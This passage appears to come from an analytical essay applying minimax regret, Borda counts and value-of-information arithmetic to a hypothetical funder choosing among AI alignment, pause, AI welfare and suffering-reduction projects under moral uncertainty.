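Joint tests need probabilities, which people may not be able to supply. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) quotes a standard definition of deep uncertainty, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Funders of AI work face all three problems.

One method designed for such cases is minimax regret, which chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 models of the climate and economy. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model, but uses regret to compare results across models because nobody can say how likely each model is to be right. *Modeling Uncertainty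 in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) cites a 2012 study by Iverson that also varied the weights on environmental and growth objectives, which is closer to moral disagreement about AI strategies.

In the funder's case, worldviews take the place of climate models. Each regret is the worldview's highest score minus its score for the option.

| Worldview | A | P | W | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total longtermist | 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
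| Suffering-focused | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Digital-minds-inclusive | 10 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Present-people | 0 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| **Largest regret** | **10** | **6** | **10** | **10** |

P is clearly the best single option, but dividing the money does slightly better. Assuming no diminishing returns, giving about two thirds to P, a fifth to A and the rest to S results in a largest regret of 5.3.

The related maximin rule picks the option whose worst score is highest. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes this rule as often too conservative. Maximin and the regret rule can disagree when all options score badly on one worldview, because regret excludes losses that no choice could avoid. The two rules must agree on the funder's table because the best score on every worldview is 10.

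Minimax regret ignores credences. P's largest regret comes from the present-people view, which would count just as much if the funder gave it 0.1% credence instead of 15%. The result also depends on the units used to compare stakes across views. If the longtermist's stakes are more than 3.3 times as large as the table assumes, P's regret on her view exceeds 10 and A ranks first.

### Changing the list of options

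A ranking can also depend on which projects the funder considered. Under the Borda rule, adding a near-copy of A puts A ahead of P. Adding a near-copy of P instead widens P's lead to 2.75 against 2.2. With both copies on the list, A and P tie at 3.2.

*Making decisions under moral uncertainty* uses a version of the rule that subtracts the number of options ranked above an option from the number ranked below it. Both versions put any given list of options in the same order, so using this one doesn't help.

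MEC's choice can also depend on which losing projects are on the list, if the funder rescales the scores for each new list. Suppose she decides that W and S have no chance of winning, drops them, and rescales the rest so that each worldview again gives its best option 10 and its worst 0. The longtermist and present-people views now give A 10 and P 0, while the other two do the reverse. A wins by 5.5 to 4.5, although P won when W and S were on the list.

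This matters because foundations usually make a shortlist before comparing projects closely. A funder can guard against it by setting each worldview's scale on a broad list of projects and keeping that scale for the shortlist. She should also test whether merging similar projects or splitting broad ones changes the ranking. Minimax regret needs the same check because it compares every option with the best one on the list.

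### What is more information worth?

Once the funder knows which inputs could change her decision, she can estimate the value of studying them. Suppose the longtermist's score for P is equally likely to be 5 or 9. The average is 7, so without further research she funds P, with an expected score of 5.85. If she learned the true figure from a study, she would fund P if it was 9, for a score of 6.65, and A if it was 5, for a score of 5.5. Her expected score with the study is the average of these, about 6.08.

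If returns don't diminish, she could spend up to 3.7% of her budget on the study, or $370,000 out of $10 million, before it cost more than it was worth. If the study had only a 75% chance of giving the right answer, the limit would fall to about $43,000, because a discouraging result would lower her estimate of the score only to 6, where A is just slightly better than P. If the true score could only be 6.5 or 7.5, the study would be worth nothing, because she would fund P either way.

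Learning which worldview was correct would be worth far more to the funder. She would then always choose an option that scored 10, and it would be worth giving up 41.5% of her budget to find out. This assumes that points mean the same on every worldview. No study is guaranteed to find the answer, so research on whether a pause would work may still be the better use of her money.

Rethink Priorities says that when a model guides hundreds of millions of dollars, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending $1 million on it. The arithmetic seems to be wrong, because a 0.001% improvement on the $200 million that its allocation assumes is worth only $2,000. Recovering $1 million would take a 0.5% improvement, which is quite plausible when projects differ so much in cost-effectiveness, so the spending could still be justified at that scale. The first payout of $700,000 would not justify it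 alone, though Rethink Priorities plans to spend more on the model as the fund grows.

### Published rankings of AI strategies

No published study appears to test how different moral weights change the ranking of alignment research, an AI slowdown, AI welfare work and work against worst-case suffering. The closest studies each cover part of this comparison.

*Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* (Soto 2024) presents a simple model in which powerful agents may or may not share our values and may or may not cooperate. It compares the value of a little more work on alignment with that of a little more work on cooperation, including cooperation among agents that don't share our values. This is close to comparing A with S, since conflict between powerful AI systems is one possible source of extreme suffering. But the model measures everything by a single set of values, so it can show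 how the comparison depends on beliefs about the world but not how it depends on moral weights.

Bostrom varies many assumptions in his model of when to launch superintelligence. For many settings, he finds it best to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A reply, *Full speed ahead*, points out that the model considers only people alive today. A funder with four worldviews could use the model's results to fill in one row of her table.

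*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* considers slowing AI from three moral perspectives and finds a long delay clearly beneficial from only one. It argues in words and doesn't score the options. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* chooses among projects, and its top ideas include talking to policymakers about extinction risk and drafting laws to reduce it. It discusses digital sentience only briefly because the topic's importance is so hard to weigh. That choice is understandable, but it can affect a ranking as much as a low moral weight would. If the invented funder left out the view that includes digital minds, A would beat P.

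### Which AI options are robust?

An AI strategy can be robust in the sense that it is acceptable under most worldviews. P is robust in this way because it scores at least 4 under every worldview, while A scores 0 under two of them. But all of P's scores depend on the campaign achieving a pause that works, and broad moral support doesn't protect against being wrong about whether it will.

Reversible options also leave room to act on new information. People can end a pause, but they may be unable to recall a superintelligence after launching it. But a pause is not fully reversible if careless developers take the lead during it, and Bostrom warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. A campaign that specifies who would end the pause, and on what evidence, is therefore more robust than one that only demands a stop.

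Other work is useful in many possible futures. Research into how AI systems work internally could help people control them, detect near misses in alignment, and look for signs of feeling. Plans for responding to accidents could help too. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that AI governance concentrates on preventing harm and is poorly prepared for surprises. It recommends testing policies against hundreds of scenarios to find where they fail, instead of designing them for one disputed forecast. This suits a funder who can still redesign a project, since she can fix the weaknesses she finds as well as compare final scores.

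The main objection is that choosing for robustness favors bland compromises. Suppose the funder adds an option that scores 5 on every worldview. Its largest regret is 5, so it beats P under minimax regret. Yet P scores at least as well on worldviews that together have 85% of her credence, and only one point lower on the remaining one, the present-people view. If the new option scored 6 everywhere, it would be an excellent choice because it would have the highest expected score as well as the smallest regret. So the funder can't tell whether an option is bland or excellent from its breadth of appeal alone.

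Caution can also mean giving up very large gains. If the longtermist's scores for A and P are really 10,000 and 7,000, choosing P gives up 3,000 points on her view, far more than the other three worldviews combined have at stake. Rethink Priorities prefers a diversified portfolio to a "fragile" optimum that might rest on a flawed assumption. This is a good reason for caution when a small correction would remove the optimum's lead, but not when the lead survives every reasonable correction. P's lead over A is small enough for robustness to settle the choice, but a funder who is confident in the longtermist's larger numbers should not give up that much expected value just to choose an option no worldview objects to.
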